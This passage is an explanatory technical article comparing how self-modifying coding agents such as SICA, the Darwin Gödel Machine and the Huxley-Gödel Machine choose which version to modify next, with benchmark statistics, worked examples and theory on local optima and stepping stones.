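# Greedy, archive-based and lineage-based search over agent self-modifications

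## Self-modifying agents and the choice of what to modify next

A self-modifying agent is an AI program that rewrites its own code to get better at its work. Most research on such programs concerns coding agents, because a program that can repair other people's software can, in principle, repair itself. The agent edits a copy of itself, so after a few rounds several versions exist, some better than the original and some worse. Each new round starts from one of these versions, and the choice matters because the budget limits the number of rounds. The version with the highest test score may not be the best starting point, because scores are noisy and a version that scores poorly now may need fewer changes than the current leader to become much better.

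### What changes and what stays fixed

An agent of this kind consists of a large language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that makes it an agent. The model is frozen, meaning it isn't trained further during the search, so every version of the agent uses the same model. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) count prompts, memory, tools and control logic as scaffold, and note that many engineers now call it a harness. The scaffold determines what text the model receives, which commands it can run, how many attempts it gets and which attempt counts as the answer.

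An agent's scaffold can greatly affect its performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair problems, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, raised a small model's score on a programming benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. However, the model's ability limits these gains. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, let a frozen model rewrite its own scaffold for text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points in four environments of moderate difficulty but did not rise in NLE, a version of the dungeon game NetHack that was beyond the model's ability. Zhou adds that rewriting also needs informative feedback, because without it the search has no basis for selecting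 changes.

A self-modification is one step in which an agent edits a copy of its own scaffold. The editing agent is the parent, and the edited copy is its child. The search stores earlier agents in an archive, from which it may draw later parents. Each child has one parent, so the archive forms a tree rooted at the original agent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) borrows the word "clade" from biology to mean an agent together with all its descendants. One clade can contain another, as the mammals contain the primates.

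Wang and colleagues write the whole process as a tree search. At each step the search either asks one agent in the tree for a child or runs one agent on one more test task. When the budget is gone it returns a single agent, a_final, and the aim is to maximise

J = E[U(a_final)],

where U(a) is the average share of tasks that agent a solves and E is the expected value over the luck of the search. Only the last agent counts. The formula gives no credit for good versions along the way, which is why a weak parent is worth considering at all.

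### One round, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a deliberately plain agent. It had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file.

Each round begins when the search picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed. In the software repair experiments, this record includes the parent's code, the log of its actions, the patch it produced, and the task's tests with their results. o1 must propose one improvement that would help with any software project, not only the one in the log, and write it as a GitHub issue, a ticket programmers use to request a bug fix or new feature. The parent then implements the improvement in a copy of its own code.

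The search then tests the copy, which is called the child. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the search discards it, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce children. Most of the changes that survive are ones a human engineer might make. One agent gained an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a single string. Others made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose among them. Sakana AI's plain-language account of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also mentions an agent that keeps a history of what it has tried and why those attempts failed.

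The design assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that does better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. If so, one test score measures both abilities. Wang and colleagues argue that the two are only loosely related, which would make the score a doubtful guide to which agent will produce good child agents.

### Hill climbing, local optima and stepping stones

Always building on the best version so far is hill climbing, usually pictured as a walker in fog who takes a step only if it leads upward. On a single smooth hill, the walker reaches the top quickly. On rougher ground, the walker ends up on a local optimum, a small summit where every step leads down even though there is higher ground elsewhere.

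Suppose an agent's scaffold has a crude file editor and a prompt written for that editor, and the agent scores 45%. A child replaces the editor with a finer one, but the prompt still describes the old tool, and the score falls to 40%. A grandchild with a corrected prompt might reach 55%, but a hill climber would never produce it, because it doesn't build on the child. The child is a stepping stone, a weaker agent that can lead to a better one. Sakana AI reports that the DGM's family tree contained such ancestors, weaker versions that a simpler hill climber might have thrown away but whose descendants made large gains.

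Weak agents are generally not good choices to modify next. Modifying an agent that scores 40% takes a round that could have gone to one that scores 45%, and many low-scoring agents are just bad. But best-only selection, which is hill climbing, can get stuck. Archive sampling reduces that risk by using some rounds to modify weaker agents, and lineage-based selection takes into account how well an agent's descendants have done.

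### From proof to test scores

The "Gödel machine" in the names of these systems is a much older design that would have avoided local optima altogether. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a proof searcher and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formal measure of expected future success that also accounts for the computing resources used. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

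Leaving the code as it is includes the option of continuing to search and finding something better later. So the proof must establish both that the rewrite helps and that it is not worth waiting for another one. This is why Schmidhuber could call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, with no local maxima, at least relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove is beneficial. Some improvements can never be proved, since Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For present-day agents, the more practical obstacle is that nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond to a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding tools to a coding agent. A testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another,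 and the effect depends on how the language model was trained.

Current systems therefore run the child on some tasks and count how many it solves. This is feasible, but a test score measures only how the child performs now, whereas the proof was meant to also cover what a different change would have achieved and how the child's own descendants would turn out. Zhang and colleagues accept that a search relying on such evidence can get stuck in a local optimum, so they keep an archive. A Gödel machine would have settled the choice of parent by proof, but when test scores replace proofs, the designer has to supply a rule for choosing one.

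### The two benchmarks

Nearly all the scores in this line of research come from two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its edit must pass both the tests that fail until the problem is solved and the tests that already passed on the old code, which catch edits that break something else. Each evaluation (one run of one agent on one task) therefore ends in a pass or fail. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task, and drew the 500 from those that remained.

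Polyglot comes from Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider. It has 225 tasks in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most require a solution written from scratch in a single file. On the public leaderboard, an agent may see the test feedback once and try again. Zhang and colleagues do not allow a second try, so their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

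Running every child on every task would cost too much, so the searches use subsets. In the DGM's runs on SWE-bench Verified, a new agent is first tested on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. Only an agent that passes more than 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on further tasks, for a total of 200. On Polyglot the stages stop at 50 tasks. Wang and colleagues reused the first 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified as SWE-Verified-60, and later papers also report scores on it. The sample is narrow. Going by the task list that Zhang and colleagues print, 35 of the 60 tasks come from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and none from the other ten projects.

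SWE-bench Verified has also become a less useful measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Reviewers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks, which suggests that those tasks had been in its training data. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

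These faults undermine claims about how good an agent is more than comparisons between search rules, provided the rival searches run the same model on the same tasks. They still weaken those comparisons, because a task does not help to tell two agents apart if no agent can pass it, or if the model passes it from memory whatever the scaffold. Rather fewer than 60 of the tasks may therefore be useful for comparing agents.

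### How much a score can be trusted

Even with perfect tasks, a pass rate on a small sample is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. For an agent that passes half its tasks, this comes to about 16 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 points on 60 and 3.5 points on 200. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified it would be 2.2. Higher scores help a little: *Mendel Gödel Machine* reached 78.3% on SWE-Verified-60, a figure that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) quotes in its review of the field, and there the standard error is still 5.3 points.

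Comparing two agents involves two such errors. If each agent is tested on a different set of 60 tasks and passes about half, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 9 points. A lead of 10 points, or six tasks, could easily be due to chance.

Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce this noise. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation from the choice of tasks cancels out, and only the tasks on which the agents disagree affect the gap. Suppose one agent solves 33 of 60 tasks and the other solves 27, with 25 solved by both. They then disagree on ten tasks, of which the first agent solves eight and the second solves two. The gap is still 10 percentage points, but its standard error falls from about 9 points to about 5. This calculation requires both agents' results on each task, not just their overall percentages.

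The highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be raised by luck than lowered by it, so a search that picks the top-scoring agent tends to overestimate how good that agent is. This may have happened in the DGM's Polyglot run, where the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14% on both. Some of that drop could also come from changes that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

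Results also vary because the models are random. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so *SWE-rebench* (2025), a later benchmark of the same type, ran each model five times over its 294 tasks. Whole searches vary too, because a different early child leads to a different tree. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DGM's Polyglot search three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That spread is reassuringly small, though three runs are few. Some papers in the field, including *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), report error bars.

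### Counting compute

A search may find a better agent only because it used more resources, so a fair comparison also needs to measure resource use. Researchers do this in several ways, which do not always lead to the same conclusion.

The simplest measure of search effort is the number of self-modifications. The DGM's main runs had 80 rounds, with one new agent in each. This count leaves out testing, which can account for most of the cost. Counting evaluations includes it, and Wang and colleagues gave each search they compared the same budget of 800 evaluations. But evaluations vary in cost. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running an agent on 60 tasks at about $350 for SWE-bench and $5 for Polyglot, with a different model on each.

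Allocated CPU-hours measure the processor time reserved for a run, whether or not the processors were busy. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for a language model to reply, and this waiting counts toward the total. A search that keeps its processors busy by working on many agents in parallel will therefore use fewer allocated hours, even if it sends just as many requests to the model. The number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, is a closer measure of the work the model does. Dollar cost also depends on the price of each model, which can change from year to year even if the search does not.

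## How each strategy picks the next agent

Every system of this kind runs much the same loop of modifying an agent, testing the result and storing it. The systems differ in how they pick the parent, which is the agent to modify next. The simplest rule picks the agent with the highest score, while the most elaborate one picks at random, with odds weighted by the results of every branch of the tree.

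### Best-only selection in SICA

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system called SICA that uses best-only selection. It stores every agent it has produced, along with the test results, and repeats these steps:

1. SICA tests the newest agent, A_i, on the whole set of benchmarks and stores the result, p_i.
2. It finds the agent with the highest stored result so far.
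3. That agent looks through the stored agents and results, decides on an improvement, and writes the next agent, A_(i+1).

The parent of A_(i+1) is therefore the agent A_j with the highest p_j among j = 0, 1, …, i. This choice is deterministic, and SICA tests each agent only once, so an agent that does not take the lead on its first test never becomes a parent. An agent that takes the lead through luck remains the parent until another agent beats its result.

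The parent can read weaker agents' code and scores before deciding what to change, although those agents are not candidates for parent themselves. SICA gives the parent a tool for summarising this history and keeps failed versions on record as examples of what to avoid.

"Best" here means the highest utility, which combines success with speed and cost:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

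The score lies between 0 and 1, and cost and time are measured per problem. If the agent is still working after 300 seconds, SICA stops it and halves U. An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. One that takes just under 300 seconds and $10 to solve it gets 0.50, barely more than the 0.49 for an agent that fails after 10 seconds at a cost of $0.10.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, for about $7,000. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini helping with reasoning. The starting agent was more elaborate than the DGM's. It could delegate work to sub-agents, and a separate overseer process checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. The test set had 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench (problems like those in programming competitions), and two sets of exercises made for the experiment,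 one on editing files and the other on finding where a codebase defines a given name.

The score on the SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% for the starting agent to 53% in round 14, and was 51% in round 15. It reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% by round 8, rose to 47% in round 9 and was back at 27% in round 13. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points near the middle of the range, so the smaller dips may be noise. The LiveCodeBench score rose only from 65% to 71%. Useful changes included editing tools that no longer overwrote whole files, and a tool in round 9 that found definitions by parsing the code.

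Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the initial improvement on SWE-bench came from quicker, cheaper editing, and that the five-minute limit, which is short for these tasks, probably held down the early scores. A second run, on mathematics and science questions, produced little improvement. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini, which was already good at such questions.

Agents can rank differently by utility than by SWE-bench score. Calculated from the published averages, with the four benchmarks weighted equally and the timeout penalty left out, utility is about 0.67 for the round-12 agent and 0.66 for the round-14 agent. But the round-14 agent scored 53% on SWE-bench, compared with 44% for the round-12 agent. A search that used only SWE-bench scores could therefore have chosen different parents.

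Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. When the first suggestions were poor, such as a focus on caching open files, later suggestions tended to be variations on them. They expect this to make results vary more from run to run. Because every parent reads the shared history, changing the rule for choosing parents might not fix the problem.

### Latest-only selection, and three meanings of "greedy"

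Latest-only selection always modifies the newest working agent. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a variant of the DGM that stores only one agent. If a child can still edit code, it replaces its parent, whatever its score, so the agents form a single chain. If the child can't, the search discards it and tries again from the same parent.

SICA's run shows how best-only selection differs from latest-only selection. The agent from round 13 scored 27% on SWE-bench, well below several earlier agents. Because SICA uses best-only selection, it lost one round and then built the round 14 agent from a better earlier one. A latest-only search would have had to build it from the 27% agent.

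Unlike best-only selection, latest-only selection can pass through a stepping stone. In the earlier example of the new file editor with an outdated prompt, it would build on the 40% child and might reach the 55% grandchild. But it would also build on a child that was simply bad, and it can't go back if the next few changes fail.

Descriptions of these systems often confuse the latest-only and best-only rules. Zhang and colleagues tested both, calling the latest-only variant "DGM without open-ended exploration" and the best-only variant "DGM Greedy". A Hugging Face summary of their paper, *Darwin Godel Machine*, labels the latest-only variant "hill-climbing", although it accepts every working child, whether that child scores higher or lower than its parent.

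Wang and colleagues use "greedy" more broadly still. They call it "overly greedy" to choose parents by benchmark score at all, because the score doesn't measure what an agent's descendants might achieve. In this sense even archive sampling is greedy, although it is random and often picks weaker agents.

### Archive sampling in the DGM

The DGM draws each parent at random from its archive. An agent's chance depends on its score and on how many working children it already has. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from Go-Explore, a 2019 algorithm that explores video games by returning to stored earlier positions. For each agent, the DGM calculates

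s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))),

h = 1 / (1 + n),

w = s × h,

where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1 and n is the number of the agent's children that can still edit code. The probability of drawing the agent is its weight w divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, as they have no failed task from which to propose an improvement.

The first formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a number s between 0 and 1. A score of 20% gives 0.05, 30% gives 0.12, 40% gives 0.27 and 50% gives 0.50, so every 10 extra points in this range roughly double the weight. The curve flattens at higher scores, and going from 70% to 80% raises s only from 0.88 to 0.95. In an archive full of strong agents, the draw would depend mostly on how many children each agent has.

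The second formula, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, favours agents the search has not yet tried to improve. One working child halves an agent's weight, and three reduce it to a quarter. An agent at 50% with one child has a weight of 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 of a childless agent at 40%. After a few successful modifications of the leader, the search therefore tends to pick other agents.

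The children's scores do not affect h. Two children that score 60% reduce their parent's weight as much as two that score 10%. Children that cannot edit code are not counted, so a parent that produces only such children keeps its full weight. The DGM therefore uses an agent's own score as its only measure of how good the agent is at producing better agents.

The weight also does not depend on how many tasks an agent was scored on. Because the DGM tests in stages, two agents may have the same weight even if one attempted 60 tasks and the other 200. On Polyglot, an agent that passes no more than 40% of its first 10 tasks is scored on those 10 alone.

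An agent only has to run and be able to edit a codebase to enter the archive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the archive as a collection of well-performing agents, but there is no minimum score beyond this check. Every eligible agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so the search can return many rounds later to an agent that proves a useful starting point.

Because the DGM keeps every agent, the small weights of many low-scoring agents can add up and make it less likely to pick the best one. Suppose the archive holds one childless agent that scores 50% and 40 childless agents that score 20%. The best agent has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.047 each, or 1.9 together, so the DGM would pick the best agent only about 21% of the time.

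The DGM draws several parents at once, two in the SWE-bench experiments and four in the Polyglot ones, and modifies them in parallel. It can draw the same agent more than once. The agents can't change this process because they aren't allowed to edit the code that maintains the archive and selects parents.

### Lineage-based selection in the HGM

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by the results of its whole clade. For each agent, Wang and colleagues add up the passes and failures in the clade and calculate

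clade pass rate = clade passes / (clade passes + clade failures).

Lineage-based search uses the success rate across an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) to estimate clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain when the search ends. Every evaluation has equal weight, so a descendant with 40 evaluations has four times the influence of one with 10. Each new result for an agent also updates the estimates for all its ancestors.

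Pooling addresses two weaknesses of individual scores. It counts descendants' results, so an agent with a modest score and good descendants can rank above one with a high score and poor descendants. The pooled rate also rests on more evaluations than any single agent's score. If an agent has no children, its clade contains no other agents, and the HGM has only that agent's results to use.

#### Choosing a parent by Thompson sampling

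The HGM picks a clade by Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing among options whose success rates are uncertain. The method represents the uncertainty about each rate as a probability distribution, draws one random number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest number. The HGM does not simply take the clade with the highest measured rate, because a rate based on a few evaluations may be far from the true rate.

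The Beta distribution here describes how plausible each pass rate between 0 and 1 is, given the results so far. Before any results it is Beta(1, 1), which makes all rates equally plausible. After s passes and f failures it is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Its mean is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), and it becomes narrower as results accumulate. For example, the mean is 0.5 both after one pass and one failure and after fifty of each, but the standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.05.

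The HGM usually draws a high number for a clade with a high success rate, so it modifies promising agents most often. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so the number drawn for it is sometimes high too. The HGM therefore selects such a clade occasionally, until further results show whether to select it more often.

The HGM also adjusts how random the choice is as the search goes on. It multiplies both parameters by a factor τ (tau), so that the draw for each agent comes from

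Beta(τ × (1 + clade passes), τ × (1 + clade failures)).

In the experiments, τ was B/b, where b is the remaining budget and B is evidently the total. It is 1 at the start, 2 when half the budget is left and 10 when a tenth is left. Multiplying the parameters by τ has the same effect as more evidence with the same proportion of passes, so the distributions become narrower and the leading clade is picked more often. The HGM therefore explores more widely early on, when there is time to benefit from a discovery, and concentrates near the end on the clades that already look best.

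#### Modifying or testing

SICA and the DGM test each new agent right after creating it. Wang and colleagues object that this means testing a new agent even after it fails nine tasks in a row, while a more promising older agent gets no evaluations. The HGM instead decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task.

It creates a new agent only when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the tree,

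where N is the number of evaluations so far. The rule comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler must decide how often to play each of several slot machines. In the version used here there is an unlimited supply of machines, so the gambler must also decide when to try a new one.

The exponent makes new agents rarer as the search goes on. A tree of 10 agents can grow only after 46 evaluations, a tree of 20 after 147 and a tree of 50 after 679. After 800 evaluations, the budget in the main comparison, the tree can hold about 56 agents, averaging 14 evaluations each. A search that ran every agent on 60 tasks could test only 13 agents with the same budget. The HGM therefore tests many more agents but collects less evidence about most of them.

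HGM also uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test, but with each agent's own passes and failures rather than those of its clade. Agents that do well get more tests than those that fail early. An agent without results starts from a wide distribution, so it has a good chance of being tested soon.

Strong agents receive more evaluations, so they have more influence on the clade's pooled pass rate. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as a soft maximum, meaning that it moves the rate from the clade's average towards that of its best agent. They want this because CMP concerns the best agent a clade will produce. The shift is only partial, so a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones can still have a low rate.

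#### Running many steps at once

In practice, each available processor runs its own HGM step and starts another as soon as it finishes. Without a safeguard, the first few children would receive most of the early tests because they were ready first. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues start by having the initial agent produce five children in parallel.

Running evaluations in parallel causes another bias, which Wang and colleagues did not remove. Easy tasks tend to finish sooner than hard ones, so an agent's first results come disproportionately from easy tasks. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly, and say the bias was barely visible after 50 evaluations. In a search with 800 evaluations, where the average agent gets about 14, many agents never reach 50. Their inflated early results also enter the clade totals,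 which probably favours clades with many recent members.

#### Choosing the final agent

When the budget runs out, HGM returns what Wang and colleagues call the best-belief agent, the one with the highest cautious estimate of its own pass rate. This estimate is a low percentile of the agent's Beta distribution. In their experiments, it is the first percentile, which the true rate exceeds with 99% probability. Their printed formula gives a probability instead of a percentile, and at that setting the probability would be the same for every agent, so the description in words is the one to follow.

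An agent that has passed 10 of 20 tasks has a cautious estimate of about 0.26. One that has passed 45 of 100 has an estimate of about 0.34, so it would be chosen despite its lower pass rate. Choosing by this estimate makes the search less likely to return an agent that was merely lucky on a few tasks. The clade is not considered at this stage, because the agent's descendants no longer matter once the search is over.

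Later systems have adopted much of this design. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Lai et al., 2026) also pools descendants' results into Beta distributions and chooses by Thompson sampling. A short Python sketch in *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) builds on the HGM. It uses the clade's results to choose which agent to test as well as which to modify, whereas the HGM chooses which agent to test based on the agents' own results.

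### One tree under all three rules

A small tree shows how the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose six agents have each attempted 20 tasks. The root, R, passed 4. It has two children, B with 10 passes and C with 8. B has two children, B1 with 6 passes and B2 with 5. C has one child, C1, with 9. All six can edit code. The table shows the results of applying the DGM's and the HGM's formulas to each agent.

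| Agent | Passes | Working children | DGM weight | DGM probability | Clade passes | Clade pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 of 20 | 2 | 0.047 × 1/3 = 0.016 | 1.8% | 42 of 120 | 0.35 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 2 | 0.500 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 18.7% | 21 of 60 | 0.35 |
| B1 | 6 of 20 | 0 | 0.119 × 1 = 0.119 | 13.4% | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| B2 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0.076 × 1 = 0.076 | 8.5% | 5 of 20 | 0.25 |
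| C | 8 of 20 | 1 | 0.269 × 1/2 = 0.134 | 15.1% | 17 of 40 | 0.425 |
| C1 | 9 of 20 | 0 | 0.378 × 1 = 0.378 | 42.4% | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |

Best-only selection ranks agents by the number of tasks they pass, so it picks B. Both earlier modifications of B in this tree produced worse agents, but best-only selection will keep modifying B until some agent passes more than 10 tasks. Latest-only selection picks the most recent agent. If that was B2, it builds on an agent that passes a quarter of its tasks.

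The DGM's weights add up to 0.890. C1's sigmoid value is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.378. It has no children, so its weight is also 0.378 and its probability is 0.378 / 0.890, or 42%. B has a higher sigmoid value, 0.5, but its two children reduce its weight to 0.167, which gives it a probability of 19%. With two draws per round, as in the SWE-bench experiments, the chance of picking C1 at least once is 67%.

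For the HGM, B's clade has 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 passes in 60 evaluations, a rate of 0.35. C's clade has 8 + 9 = 17 in 40, or 0.425, and C1 alone has 9 in 20, or 0.45. With τ at 1, the HGM draws from Beta(22, 40) for B, Beta(18, 24) for C and Beta(10, 12) for C1. When it also draws for the other three agents, C1 has the highest draw about half the time, C about a third of the time and B about one time in twenty. If the results were the same with an eighth of the budget left, τ would be 8, and C1 would have the highest draw about 70% of the time and B less than 1%.

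Both the DGM and the HGM favour C1 over B, the DGM because B already has two working children and the HGM because those children did badly. If those children had passed 16 and 15 tasks, B's own weight in the DGM would still be 0.167, but its clade pass rate in the HGM would be 41 of 60, or 0.68.

The HGM would still be more likely to test B than any other agent, because B has the best results of its own. Those tests could restore B's chances of becoming a parent. If B attempted 40 more tasks and passed 20, its clade would have 41 passes in 100 evaluations, raising the clade's pass rate from 0.35 to 0.41. Before running more tests, though, the HGM would create more agents, because 120^0.6 is about 17.7 and the tree has only six. If the HGM had run the search from the start, it would have spread the 120 evaluations over about 18 agents.

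All these choices are based on little evidence. With 20 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 11 percentage points, and B leads C1 by a single task. If C1 had passed 7 tasks instead of 9, its probability of being picked by the DGM would fall from 42% to 26%, close to B's 24%. The HGM's rates would be nearly equal, at 0.35 for B and C1 and 0.375 for C.

Suppose the search next modifies C1, and the new child, D, passes only 3 of 20 tasks. Best-only selection still picks B. In the DGM, C1's weight halves to 0.189 because C1 now has a child. Its probability of being selected drops to 26%, but it is still the most likely parent. In the HGM, C1's clade pass rate falls to 12 of 40 (0.30) and C's falls to 20 of 60 (0.33). B's clade, still at 0.35, now has the highest rate in the tree.

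If D passes 12 tasks instead, best-only selection switches to D, and the DGM picks D 51% of the time. C1's weight in the DGM falls to 0.189, as it did when D failed. In the HGM, C1's clade pass rate rises to 21 of 40, or 0.525, which makes C1 more likely to be modified again.

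## What theory and simulation establish

The case for building on weaker agents predates self-modifying coding agents and comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program improves solutions through repeated variation and selection. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that a score measuring closeness to a goal can lead such a search away from the goal, a problem researchers call deception. One of its examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls both fingers outwards. To escape, the person must first push the fingers together, but a search that rewarded only visible progress would never do this because it looks like moving backwards.

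Lehman and Stanley compared two evolutionary searches on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot was steered by a small neural network, which evolution altered. One search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for stopping where earlier ones had not. In the harder maze, where dead ends led close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the goal-based search in 3. A control that selected networks at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better there than random selection. In an easier maze, both searches always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the goal-based search 56,334.

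Novelty search largely lost its advantage over goal-based search when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then stop in endless new places outside the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-based search succeeded in 2, which is not a significant difference. A coding agent's scaffold is more like the open maze, since there are endless new but useless ways to change a program.

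Unlike novelty search, the DGM still favours high scores when it samples from its archive, and its novelty bonus depends on how many children an agent has, not on whether it behaves differently from others. Even in the easier maze, novelty search tried more than 200 robots for every agent the DGM creates in 80 rounds. The maze results show that deception can defeat a search guided by scores, but not that a small archive of coding agents will contain a useful stepping stone or that the search will build on it in time.

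### How long a stepping stone takes to pay off

Suppose the leading agent scores 50% and two changes to it are possible, A and B. A alone lowers the score by 5 points, B alone leaves it unchanged, and both together raise it by 20. If scores are exact, best-only selection never builds on the agent with A, because that agent scores 45%.

An archive search can build on the agent with A. If the search picks that agent in 5% of rounds, and each attempt has a 10% chance of adding B, the chance of success per round is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the average wait is 200 rounds. If the search picks that agent in 20% of rounds, the average wait falls to 50. The table gives the chance of finding the pair within a given number of rounds after A appears.

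| Rounds | Search picks A 5% of the time | Search picks A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 26% |
| 80 | 33% | 80% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% |

With a budget like SICA's 15 rounds or the DGM's 80, an archive that rarely returns to A will usually miss the pair, and the rounds it uses on weak agents can't go to the leader. It isn't known in advance which weak agent is valuable, so the search has to spread its visits over all of them. If ten weak agents each get 5% of the rounds, only half the rounds are left for the rest of the archive.

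The DGM's formula would probably make the wait longer. In an archive of 20 agents with equal weights, each agent has a 5% chance of being selected, and this chance shrinks as the archive grows. The DGM also halves A's weight after its first working child, even if that child lacks B.

Best-only selection can still reach the agent with both A and B. Since B alone leaves the score unchanged, a search that keeps the newer agent in a tie could add B first and then A without lowering the score. Noise can also help. If the leader and the agent with A each attempt their own 60 tasks, the agent with A will score higher about a quarter of the time, though less often if luck has already raised the leader's recorded score.

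A single self-modification might also include both changes. If 10% of edits to the leader contain A and 10% contain B, independently of each other, then 1% contain both, and the average wait is 100 rounds, half that of the archive that picks A 5% of the time. A language model could make both changes together more often than this, because when it writes a new file editor it may also write the new prompt that the editor needs.

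### Theorems on valleys and archives

Theorists use the term "fitness valley" for a dip like the one at A. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) works out how long different searches take to cross one. Its solutions are strings of n bits. A valley's length is the number of bits that separate its two sides, and its depth is how far the score drops between them.

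One search flips each bit with probability 1/n and never accepts a lower score, so it has to cross the valley in a single jump. The chance of flipping exactly the right i bits is

(1/n)^i × (1 − 1/n)^(n − i).

With 100 bits, the chance of flipping exactly two particular bits in one step is about 1 in 27,000, and for three it is about 1 in 2.7 million. This search's expected time to cross a valley therefore grows exponentially with the valley's length. The other searches flip one bit at a time but sometimes accept a lower score. The Metropolis algorithm, for example, accepts a drop of size d with probability exp(−αd), so a larger α makes drops less likely to be accepted. The crossing time for these searches depends mainly on the valley's depth.

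Accepting worse versions therefore helps most when the valley is long and shallow. The valley in the A and B example is shallow but only two changes long, so a search could realistically jump across it instead. The advantage also depends on the valley's shape. Oliveto and colleagues cite an earlier example by Jansen and Wegener in which, as the problem grows, the two kinds of search take equally long.

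These searches hold only one solution at a time, so they are closer to latest-only selection than to an archive. Latest-only selection corresponds to α = 0, where the search accepts every drop, however large. In the bit-string model it would wander at random. With coding agents it can make progress only if the edits tend to be improvements.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) gives a proof that directly involves an archive. It compares two searches that store the same number of solutions, choose parents from them uniformly at random and mutate those parents in the same way. In the first, a new solution replaces the worst member of the population if it is better. The second, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into cells by some feature of their behaviour and keeps the best one in each cell, so a low-scoring solution can survive if it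 is the best in its cell.

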